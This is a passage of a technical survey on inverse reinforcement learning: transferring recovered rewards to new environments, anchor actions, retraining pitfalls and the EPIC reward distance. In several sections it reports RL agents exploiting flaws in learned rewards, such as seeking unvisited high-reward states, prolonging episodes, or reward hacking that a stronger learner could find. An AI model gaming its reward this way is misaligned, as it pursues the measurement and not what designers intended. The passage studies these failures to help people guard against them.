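A pair of environments can pass the rank test and still reveal almost nothing about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, 0 and 1, a reward of 1 in state 1 and a discount of 0.9. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, but one of the two actions in state 0 raises it by β. For any β above zero the rank is 3, so an observer who knew both policies perfectly could recover the reward.

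With β = 0.01, however, the expert avoids that action with probability 0.502, and an expert with the opposite reward would avoid it with probability 0.498. About 49,000 observations of state 0 are needed before these probabilities are two standard errors apart. With less data, a method could easily return the reward with its sign reversed.

The reversed reward does serious harm in a third environment, where the agent can remain in state 0 or leave for state 1 and stay there for good. An agent trained on it remains in state 0 with probability 0.959 at each step, compared with 0.213 under the true reward. It loses 4.81 of a possible 16.20 in discounted reward and entropy. (The paper's formula for these dynamics has s = 1 where s = 0 is needed to produce its figure of 4.81.)

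This problem is visible in the system's singular values but not in its rank. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest, since the smallest is always zero. For the two-state world with original and swapped controls, the singular values are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the ratio is 2. For the example above with β = 0.01, they are 2, 0.92, 0.0014 and 0, so the ratio is over 1,400. In that example, errors in the estimated log-probabilities can become about 700 times as large in the recovered values.

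Errors in the estimated dynamics can also affect the rank test. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true environments pass the test if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. In the example, this condition holds only if ε is below 0.0008.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an angle to measure how different two environments are. In each environment, the shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards, and demonstrations there cannot be used to distinguish rewards that differ only by a shaping term. Two such subspaces always share the direction of constant rewards, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second, θ, is small when they nearly share another direction. It is 53° for the original and swapped controls,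 but only 0.37° for the example with β = 0.01.

They prove that if both experts are within ε of optimal under the recovered reward, a policy trained on that reward in any new environment loses at most a constant times ε/sin²(θ/2). Dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies the error by 5 for the swapped controls and by nearly 100,000 for the near-failure. With rewards up to 1, an entropy weight of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the constant includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. They acknowledge that the constants are large and could perhaps be reduced. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting losses.

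In their experiments, two experts crossed a grid, one with wind from a fixed direction and the other with wind at right angles to it. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and, as predicted, the recovered reward transferred better, both to a third wind direction and to a windless grid with shifted controls. The experiments varied the number of demonstrations per expert from a thousand to a million.

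If the possible rewards are bounded, a reward that fits a single expert is guaranteed to transfer approximately to dynamics close to the original ones. This agrees with the earlier result that a small change in dynamics does serious damage only when rewards are very large.

### Choosing which environments to use

Changing the environment is often easier than collecting demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can easily alter an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose from a fixed set of environments so that the expert demonstrates as little as possible.

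They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with bounded unknown weights, and that the entropy weight is known. They also assume that the expert is soft-optimal, although an extension allows for errors in the expert model at the cost of an additional loss. Episodes have a fixed length, and the algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, it asks for demonstrations in each environment in turn and fits the reward weights to all the data.
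2. In the active phase, it computes how strongly the expert's policy in each environment would respond to small changes in the weights. It compares this with the information already collected, asks for demonstrations where the most remains to be learned, and refits the weights.

The warm-up is necessary in theory because the response depends on the true reward, so a poor early estimate could direct the expert to uninformative environments. A change in the weights remains undetermined if it does not affect the policy in any available environment.

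After n rounds, the largest loss in any environment in the set is at most of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on the number of directions in which the demonstrations can determine the weights, not on the number of environments. The guarantee holds only if the warm-up takes no more than half of the rounds. An environment outside the set has an additional loss from weights that matter there but have no effect in the available environments, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

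Users can't compute the required length of the warm-up, because it depends on the unknown reward. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues therefore set it to a third of the budget. They also tested a version with no warm-up, which the guarantee does not cover. The baselines were:

- cycling through the environments;
- an earlier method that picks environments where the current reward estimate should perform worst;
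- inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL and behavioural cloning, each with demonstrations from one randomly chosen environment;
- RIME, which learns a single robust policy from several environments.

The first experiments used sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments, while in the "mixed" sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

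| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier selection method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse RL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the evenly different sets, most of the improvement comes from using several environments, and choosing them carefully adds little. In the mixed sets, choosing environments actively reduces the loss by about a third compared with cycling through them. The theorem does not explain this gain, because its guarantee is better than the one for cycling only when there are more environments than identifiable directions, and these sets had only ten environments.

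A policy trained on a reward learned from a single environment did worse in new environments than a cloned policy that ignored the change in dynamics. GAIL's reward did worst, as expected, because its discriminator's output describes the difference between the expert and one particular learner.

Villin and colleagues say that their approach needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines. The figure comes from their second experiment, which used 100 random mazes of 49 squares and three goals. The version without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached in 100. The full two-phase algorithm caught up with that version only after about 60 demonstrations. The saving is largest for the version without a warm-up, which has no guarantee, and when many of the available environments are redundant.

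The active method often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. An environment can therefore be informative about the reward even when the expert cannot do the task there.

All these experiments used small environments with exact calculations. The method must compute an optimal policy for each environment, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and Wu (2026) also choose informative environments first, then ask for kinds of feedback that take little effort to give. With the same feedback budget, their method had lower losses in unseen environments than one that spread its questions evenly. They prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons constrain the reward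 more than the other kinds of feedback they study, so a user need not ask only for demonstrations.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually have data from only one environment, so they assume they know the reward of one action, which they call the anchor action. In a well-known model of a bus company that decides when to replace engines, the anchor action is replacement, since its cost is part of the model's specification. In other models, the anchor action is to do nothing, and its reward is set to zero.

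Kang gives a short proof, following the economists Magnac and Thesmar, that this is enough. Call the anchor action a₀ and its known reward g(s). Since the log-probability of an action is its soft advantage,

log π(a₀|s) = g(s) + γE[v(s') | s, a₀] − v(s).

Rearranging gives an equation whose only unknown is v:

v(s) = g(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[v(s') | s, a₀]

This is the equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with g − log π(a₀|s) as the reward. It has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. If the expert rarely takes the anchor action in a state, −log π(a₀|s) is large, and the state must be valuable because of its other actions. Once v is known, the usual formula gives the reward of every action.

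For the two-state expert that dislikes switching, let the anchor be "stay", with a reward of 0. Then v(s) = 0.313 + 0.5v(s) in both states, so v = 0.627. The reward for "switch" is −1.313 + 0.627 − 0.313 = −1, which is the correct value.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. This is true within the original environment, where any choice of g gives a reward that fits the expert. In a new environment, a wrong choice can make the agent perform much worse. For example, the original two-state expert gets 1 for each step that begins in B. If we wrongly assume that "stay" is worth 0 in both states, the equations give v(A) = 1.948 and v(B) = 0.948, and the recovered reward is 1 for "switch" in A and −1 for "switch" in B. This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly, but after the controls are swapped,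 an agent trained on it goes to B with probability 0.182, compared with 0.622 for the true reward and 0.378 for a copied policy.

### Recovering the reward without an adversary

Once a user has fixed the anchor, the rest is a standard estimation problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents GenPQR, which has no discriminator and does not run a learner in the environment. The user chooses a distribution μ(a|s) over actions and specifies the average reward g(s) under that distribution in every state. This generalizes the anchor-action assumption, which is the case where μ puts all its weight on one action.

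The method first trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π. It then estimates a function Q that satisfies

Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[ Σ μ(a'|s') Q(s', a') ],

where the sum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. To do this, it starts from Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, and fits Q to the results by regression. It repeats this with the new Q until the estimates settle. Finally, the reward is Q(s, a) minus the average of Q under μ, plus g(s). The recorded next states take the place of a model of the dynamics.

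This procedure shows that identification doesn't depend on adversarial training. A converged AIRL discriminator provides log π, which a classifier can estimate directly, and the rest of the identification comes from the assumption about g. A user who has already run AIRL can keep its learned policy for the classification step and discard its reward. The paper did this to compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs a fixed anchor action, in a simulated task with deterministic dynamics. Both methods started from the same AIRL policies. With 200 demonstrations and a rare anchor action, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70.

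DeepPQR learns the anchor's value only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. When the number of actions rose from five to 40, those transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4. GenPQR uses all transitions, and its error stayed below 0.5.

Records of outcomes can supply g when no action has a known reward. In a hospital, for example, one dataset might record treatments without outcomes, and another might record outcomes without treatments. If both come from doctors who follow the same policy, the average outcome in each state is the average reward under that policy, so μ can be that policy. In a simulation with 20 actions and 5,000 additional outcome records, this reduced the error from 0.443 with an anchor action to 0.210.

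The error bound for GenPQR grows as the expert's least likely action becomes rarer, because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. Nearly deterministic experts are therefore difficult for this method too. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar order of steps for many tasks in one environment. It first fits a shared model of the policies, then recovers the rewards from a small set of shared functions.

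### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) solves the equations for the original and new environments at once. The natural procedure is to recover the reward first and then treat it as exact while training in the new environment, but any failure to solve the original equations then becomes an error in the new reward. The paper uses a minimax problem in which one set of functions provides candidate values and another is used to find where the equations fail. This solves the equations from samples and does not involve telling an expert from a learner.

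In the joint problem, the equation for the new environment includes a correction for how much the remaining error in the original equations would shift the reward. To first order, the correction cancels this shift. Errors from estimating the dynamics of either environment remain, as does the need to choose g correctly.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments, using no treatment as the anchor. They had 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the new environment. The joint method estimated how well patients would do much more accurately, reducing the mean squared error in the new state values from 83.4 to 6.7. It improved the choice of treatments only slightly, with the loss of the resulting policy falling from 0.171 to 0.168. The gains in accuracy were largest when demonstrations were scarce.

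### What each approach asks of the user

| Approach | What the user needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of dynamics | The same expert in both, and data on how actions work in each | The environments may be too similar |
| Two discount factors | Experts with the same reward and known, different discounts | Discounts are hard to observe |
| Actively chosen environments | An expert on call, environments that are easy to change, known features and entropy weight | No available environment may reveal what matters in the new one |
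| Known reward for one action, or a known average | A correct value in every state | A wrong value still fits the demonstrations |
| Joint estimation | A known reward as above, and data from the new environment | It corrects estimation errors, but not a wrong anchor |

For a robot in a laboratory, the easiest option is usually to add a second set of dynamics. Researchers may be unable to change the environment for drivers, patients or firms, but a tax reform or a new road can serve as the second environment if preferences stay the same. An anchor makes sense when the user knows the cost of an action, such as replacing an engine. Setting the anchor to zero by convention is much riskier if the reward will be used under new dynamics.

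The approaches also differ in whether the data can show that the user's assumption is wrong. With an anchor, every possible policy has a reward that fits it, so no demonstration in the original environment can contradict the assumption. Two environments give |S| × |A| equations for at most 2|S| − 1 quantities that matter, so at least one equation is left to check the assumption. A user who must rely on an anchor can therefore test it with a few demonstrations in a second environment. In the two-state world, the wrong anchor predicts that the expert will go to B 18% of the time after the swap, and a few dozen of the expert's moves would show that the true figure is about 62%.

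## Training a new policy on the recovered reward

Whether a reward comes from AIRL, a second environment or an anchor action, training a policy on it is ordinary reinforcement learning. But unlike a reward that a designer wrote, a recovered reward may have an arbitrary zero point and scale, and its values are unreliable in places without data. It can therefore fit the expert perfectly and still train a bad policy, even in the original environment. A careful procedure has six steps:

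1. Freeze the reward, and save it without any normalisation.
2. Choose which part to train on. For new dynamics this is usually g, for the reasons given earlier.
3. Set the offset so that the reward after the end of an episode is zero.
4. Set the scale by giving entropy the same weight as during inference, which is 1 for AIRL.
5. Train a new policy from random initial weights. The old learner already behaves well, so starting from it could hide faults in the reward.
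6. Watch for episodes that never end or end at once, for a policy much more or less random than the expert, and for high rewards in states that the training data did not cover.

Zhang and colleagues recommend recovering the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and then retraining with soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO learns only from the current policy's data, while SAC reuses old data and so needs less experience. They argue against using SAC to recover the reward, saying that reusing old data requires weighting it by a ratio of action probabilities, which adds variance. This argument does not apply to standard SAC, which uses no such ratio.

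A better reason to prefer current data when recovering a reward is that AIRL's discriminator contains the current learner's action probabilities, so transitions from earlier learners bias f. If the learner in the two-state world already matches the expert, but half of the stored transitions come from the coin-flipping beginner, the best-fitting g has a gap of about 1.8 between B and A instead of 1.

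Zhang and colleagues' listing of their procedure also defines the saved reward as log D − log(1 − D), the logit. Anyone following it should save g instead.

### Episodes that the agent can end

Demonstrations do not determine the additive constant in the reward. If every episode lasts T steps, adding c to each reward adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same. But if the agent can end the episode, T depends on its actions, so the constant can change which policy is best.

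For example, an agent in a room might have two actions, "stay" and "exit". The true reward is −1 per step, including the exit step, and the discount factor is 0.5. If a method recovers this reward with a constant of +2 added, each step gives +1.

| Reward per step | Return from exiting at once | Return from staying forever |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (true) | −1 | −2 |
| +1 (recovered) | 1 | 2 |

The best policy under the recovered reward never exits. A soft-optimal agent exits with probability 0.550 under the true reward and 0.222 under the recovered one. With a discount of 0.99, these probabilities become 0.630 and about 10⁻⁴³. A negative constant has the opposite effect and can make an agent quit a task it should continue.

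The constant is harmful only because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. We can treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. Most training code implicitly gives this state a reward of zero. If the constant were added there too, it would again have no effect on which policy is optimal.

AIRL can learn a reward for the absorbing state if its data include steps spent there. In this example, one solution of the equations for g and h is g(room) = −1 and g(exit) = 0. Training could just as well end with h higher by 4 in both states, which gives g(room) = 1 and g(exit) = 2. Subtracting g(exit) from both values restores the true reward. The absorbing state should have only one action, because two equivalent actions would give the agent an entropy bonus of log 2 on every step after it leaves.

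Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's usual loss leaves out the absorbing state, so the discriminator cannot learn that state's reward. In the example, g(room) could take any value. A simple fix is to set h to zero at the exit during adversarial training. The expert's true soft value there is zero, so this removes the free constant, and the equations for "stay" and "exit" then give g(room) = −1.

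Another remedy is to make all episodes equally long by keeping the agent in a final state until a time limit. Gleave and Toyer recommend this for comparing algorithms, and the imitation library by default raises an error if episodes vary in length. According to its documentation, designers choose the conditions for ending an episode with the task in mind, so they contain information about the reward. In some common test tasks, such as balancing a pole, a method can succeed by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative.

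### The potential at the end of an episode

Keeping the shaping term raises a related problem in episodic tasks. Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task with a bounded potential, γ^TΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. If the episode ends, that term remains, and its value depends on the state where the agent finished.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of zero and a discount of 0.5, the shaped returns are 105 and 500, so the agent chooses the goal with no reward. Grześ shows that the potential has to be zero at every goal to prevent this. His doctoral thesis had set the shaping term to zero on the final step, which leaves the potential of the last state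 before the goal in the return.

The potential left over in a reward recovered by AIRL can be useful. In the room example, suppose that training ended with g(room) = 1, g(exit) = 2 and h(exit) = 4. Apart from a term that is the same for both, an agent trained on the whole of f receives 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 for exiting at once and 2 for staying forever. The difference of 1 in favour of exiting is correct, because the potential at the exit makes up for the wrong constant in g. If we set h(exit) to zero only when retraining, the return from exiting falls to 1 and the agent stays. A user should either keep f exactly as AIRL learned it, or drop h and correct the constant in g.

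Time limits have a similar effect. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that practitioners very often split an agent's experience into finite episodes, which can end in states with any potential. If h equals the true soft value, the leftover term helps by estimating the reward and entropy that the limit cut off, but this estimate may be wrong under new dynamics. It is safer to train on g and have the algorithm estimate the value of the last state, instead of treating the time limit as a real ending.

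### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

GAIL and related methods often train the learner on −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or on log D, which is always negative. Here D is high for the expert. If the reward is zero after an episode ends, the positive form encourages the agent to prolong the episode and the negative form encourages it to finish, even if the discriminator has learned nothing.

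*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle to the goal. A learner reaches the middle, goes back to the start, and then follows the expert's route. The best discriminator between them outputs 1/2 for the step from start to middle, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. The positive form turns these into rewards of 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms.) With a discount of 0.99, the learner's route returns 2.44 and the expert's 1.78. The expert's route has the higher return only if the discount is below about 0.73.

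Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how well a learner could do with only the sign of the reward. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls over, and fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so the positive form gave the same reward at every step. Without any demonstrations, the learner reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. On two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

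To fix this, they added the absorbing state to both the expert's and the learner's data, marked it with an extra input to the discriminator, and learned its reward like any other. With this change, the learner quickly learned the arm tasks. They also tried directly calculating the value of finishing as γ/(1 − γ) times the absorbing reward, but this was much less stable. With a discount of 0.99, the calculation multiplies any error in the absorbing reward by 99.

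The logit can be positive or negative, but it is biased too. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative at first and the learner may end episodes early to avoid them.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared these rewards on small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the episode. In the other three tasks, the agent can also end it by failing, for example by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table gives the share of successful episodes, out of 20 for each of three random seeds.

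| Reward for the learner | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log 0.5, no discriminator training | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

A constant penalty was enough to solve the Empty task every time. The learned absorbing reward scored close to chance on the GoToDoor task, where one door in four is correct. Jena and colleagues attribute this to every episode ending in the same absorbing state, whether the agent succeeds or fails, so a large reward there also encourages failure. Giving success and failure separate absorbing states should help. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so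 their results don't directly test the original.

Jena and colleagues argue that the logit is unbiased, but their proof assumes that the discriminator always gives +R for the expert's action and −R for any other, which a real discriminator does not do. The experiments also weaken the case for judging a recovered reward by the original learner's performance, because the way episodes end could explain much of that learner's success in many tasks.

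### Scale and the entropy weight

Because AIRL assumes an entropy weight of 1, a new agent matches the expert's randomness only if it also uses a weight of 1. With the correct reward for the two-state world, a new agent moves to B with probability 0.622 at a weight of 1, 0.993 at a weight of 0.1, and 0.512 at a weight of 10.

Retraining with the expert's own entropy weight is a mistake, even if we know it. AIRL has already divided the reward by that weight, so using it again would in effect divide twice. Someone who cares more about good performance than a faithful copy may still choose a lower weight, because it makes the agent pursue the same reward more consistently.

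Some algorithms, including PPO with its usual entropy coefficient, count only the entropy at the current step and ignore the later entropy that an action makes available. To match the soft-optimal model, we can add −log π(a|s) to the reward at each step, where π is the new agent's policy.

The reward scale has a large effect in practice. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that when rewards are small, the policy becomes nearly uniform and fails to exploit them. In those experiments, the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning.

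A later version of the algorithm, in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), adjusts the entropy weight automatically until the policy reaches a chosen level of entropy. This can hide an error in the scale of the recovered reward. The expert in the two-state world has an entropy of 0.663. With that as the target, the agent moves to B with probability 0.622 whether the recovered reward there is 1 or 100. The target is wrong, however, if the new agent should be more or less random than the expert. With a discount of 0.9, for example, the true reward implies a probability of 0.711 and an entropy of 0.601, but the algorithm would hold the probability at 0.622. Fixing the entropy weight at 1 avoids this error because the policy's entropy can then change with the discount.

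Normalising the reward can change both its scale and its additive constant. The imitation library's normalising wrapper subtracts the running mean of the reward and scales it by the running variance, according to imitation's *Reward Networks*. In the room example, every step gives −1, so subtracting the mean leaves a reward of zero and removes the penalty for staying. The agent's probability of exiting falls from 0.550 to 0.382, because it can collect more entropy bonus by staying.

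To see how normalisation affects the reward's scale, suppose the running statistics come from an agent that spends half its time in each state of the two-state world. The normalised reward is then −1 in A and +1 in B, whether the original gap was 1 or 100, so the new agent moves to B with probability 0.731 in either case.

By default, the wrapper also updates its statistics each time it computes a reward for policy training, so the reward keeps changing. The library saves the wrapper with the reward network, but its loading function lets the user omit or freeze the normalisation. If large rewards make training unstable, it is safer to divide the reward and the entropy weight by the same number, which leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged.

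### States without training data

Like f, g is unreliable in states that neither the expert nor the learner visited, and a new agent may seek out those states if g is high there.

Suppose a third state, C, is added to the two-state world, and the agent can now move from any state to any other. If the network outputs 0 for C, the probability of moving there depends on the arbitrary constant in g(A) and g(B). With g(A) = −0.974 and g(B) = 0.026, the probability is 0.381. With g(A) = −5 and g(B) = −4, which fit the demonstrations equally well, it is 0.821. Correcting the constant afterwards does not change this probability, because the correction raises all three rewards by the same amount.

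Experiments show that new agents do fall into such traps. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained new agents on frozen learned rewards. These rewards came from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, not from a discriminator, but they are also unreliable away from the data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. Longer training improved the original agent but made agents later trained on the frozen reward worse. With the longest training, almost all the comparisons were between examples of good behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward therefore guided new agents poorly, because they start out behaving badly. They did not find the same trend in small grid environments.

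AIRL could have this problem too, since a learner that soon matches the expert supplies few examples of bad behaviour. Keeping transitions from past versions of the learner, as Fu and colleagues did, provides more of these examples but introduces the bias described earlier.

In one of the grid environments, McKinney and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely left the inner room, and some of the learned rewards were wrongly high outside it. New agents trained on a single reward network varied widely in performance, and many earned almost nothing. When they averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The averaged reward had less extreme values outside the inner room. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five.

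*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found that such errors can occur even when a network learns directly from the true reward. The network closely matched the true reward on the kind of transitions it had trained on, but gave very different values in altered versions of the environment. In one version, the learned reward would have led an agent to an object that destroyed the goal. In another, the learned reward was distorted but still trained a good policy.

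The length of training also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct faulty rewards, then trained new policies on the corrected ones. These policies were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, the new policy performed worse when it trained for many more steps than the original policy had during the repair. The paper therefore recommends training both for the same number of steps. This is a sensible precaution, but a reward that works only if training stops in time still has a fault that a stronger learner could find.

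One way to reduce the risk is to regularise the discriminator by adding a term to its loss that discourages overfitting. Kostrikov and colleagues used a gradient penalty, which controls how steeply the discriminator's output changes with its input. This discourages sharp peaks in the reward close to the data, but has little effect far away. The penalty also moves the optimum away from the exact log-ratio of expert to learner, so f is no longer exactly the soft advantage. A weak penalty is therefore better when the reward needs to be accurate.

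Another way is to update the reward with new data. After training an agent on the frozen reward, we can inspect the states where it collects the most reward, obtain new information about them, and refit. In the original environment, we can add the new agent's transitions to the discriminator's data as learner examples. This does not work in a new environment. The old demonstrations contain no examples of the new states, so the discriminator would learn to penalise all of them, good or bad. We need further demonstrations or other feedback instead.

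A user can also penalise the agent for straying from known states. The imitation library can train several reward networks and add a multiple of their outputs' standard deviation to their mean. A negative multiple lowers the reward where the networks' outputs differ, which tends to happen away from the data. If five networks give C rewards of 3, −1, 0, 2 and −2, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 1.9, so a multiple of −1 reduces the reward to about −1.5.

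Rewards from separate AIRL runs need a common zero point before they are compared. Otherwise, differences in their arbitrary constants look like disagreement in every state. The penalty also discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar states that are safe, which is a serious drawback if the new task requires going there.

### When to keep the shaping term

If the dynamics and discount factor are unchanged, training on f can be much faster than training on g. Suppose the only reward is at the end of a ten-step corridor. With g, an algorithm that updates its value estimates one step at a time has to carry that reward back through the corridor before its estimate for the first step rises. With f, each step's reward already includes the change in the expert's soft value, so the agent can learn the right action from the immediate reward.

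*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) explains why this works. A learner shaped with potential Φ behaves like an unshaped learner whose action values start at Φ(s) instead of zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the equivalence holds for learners that store a separate value for each state-action pair and choose actions based only on differences between those values. It may not hold exactly for neural networks.

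A user can therefore get much of the same benefit by training on g and starting the new agent's value estimates from h. This is often better than training on f when the dynamics change, since training can correct a bad starting estimate. Under new dynamics, f can slow learning because it contains the old soft values, which draw the agent towards states that are no longer useful. This can happen even if f takes the next state as input and so still gives the right policy in the end.

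## Checking a recovered reward

In simulated test problems, researchers can compare the recovered reward with the true one. When the true reward is unknown, they have to judge the recovered reward by its values and by the policies trained on it. Neither check is straightforward, because rewards with very different values can be equivalent, and a wrong reward can still produce a good imitator.

### Comparisons that mislead

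In the two-state world, the stored f(s, s') trains the right policy with either set of controls, but its root-mean-square difference from the true reward over the four moves is 1.35. A reward of zero everywhere is closer, at 0.71, and so is the reversed reward (1 in A and 0 in B), at 1.00. Correlation is no better a test, because the true reward depends only on the present state and this f only on the next one, so their correlation over the four moves is zero.

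A small difference between two rewards also doesn't guarantee that they rank policies similarly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a tiny number makes it very close to its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

Good imitation in the original environment is also weak evidence that the recovered reward is correct. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three destinations. An agent whose reward swaps the second and third still goes to the user's first choice, but if that becomes unreachable, the agent goes to the user's third choice instead of the second.

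The reward can fail even in an unchanged environment. Gleave and colleagues trained a learner alongside a state-only AIRL reward in a maze where a point has to get round a wall. The learner averaged a return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the frozen AIRL reward in the same maze averaged −27.3. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable on the transitions the original learner made, but not on those of an agent starting from scratch.

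### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes shaping, constants and scale before comparing two rewards.

1. For each state s, compute m(s), the average reward for leaving s. Draw the actions and next states independently, whether or not the action could lead there. Let M be the average of m over all states.
2. Replace each reward R(s, a, s') with its canonical form, C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') − m(s) + γm(s') − γM.
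3. After doing this for both rewards, sample transitions and compute the correlation ρ between the two sets of canonical values. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the canonical values are perfectly correlated, 0.707 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposed.

To see why step 2 removes shaping, let Φ̄ be the average potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R and γΦ̄ − Φ(s) to m(s). Subtracting m(s) therefore removes Φ(s), adding γm(s') removes γΦ(s'), and subtracting γM removes the remaining constants. Any remaining positive scale factor does not affect the correlation.

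In the two-state world with uniform sampling, the true reward has m(A) = 0, m(B) = 1 and M = 0.5. Its canonical form is 0.25 for arriving in B and −0.25 for arriving in A. For both stored versions of f, m(A), m(B) and M all equal −0.724, so the canonical form is f + 0.724.

| State | Action | Next state | Possible with | True reward | f(s, s') | f(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | original controls | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
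| A | switch | B | original controls | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | stay | B | original controls | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | switch | A | original controls | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| A | stay | B | swapped controls | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| A | switch | A | swapped controls | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | stay | A | swapped controls | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | switch | B | swapped controls | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

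The canonical f(s, s') matches the true reward in every row, so its distance is 0. The canonical f(s, a) matches in four rows and has the opposite sign in the other four, so the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.707.

EPIC also takes little compute. For a simple task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the rewards would have taken about four hours.

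### Which transitions to sample

The result for f(s, a) depends entirely on which rows of the table we sample in step 3.

| Transitions sampled | Distance of f(s, s') | Distance of f(s, a) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0 | 0.707 |
| Possible with the original controls | 0 | 0 |
| Possible with the swapped controls | 0 | 1 |

f(s, a) trains the right policy only with the original controls, so all three of its results are correct for the transitions sampled. Someone who samples only from the environment of the demonstrations would get a distance of zero and miss the failure with other controls. The sample should therefore include the transitions that can happen where the new agent will act.

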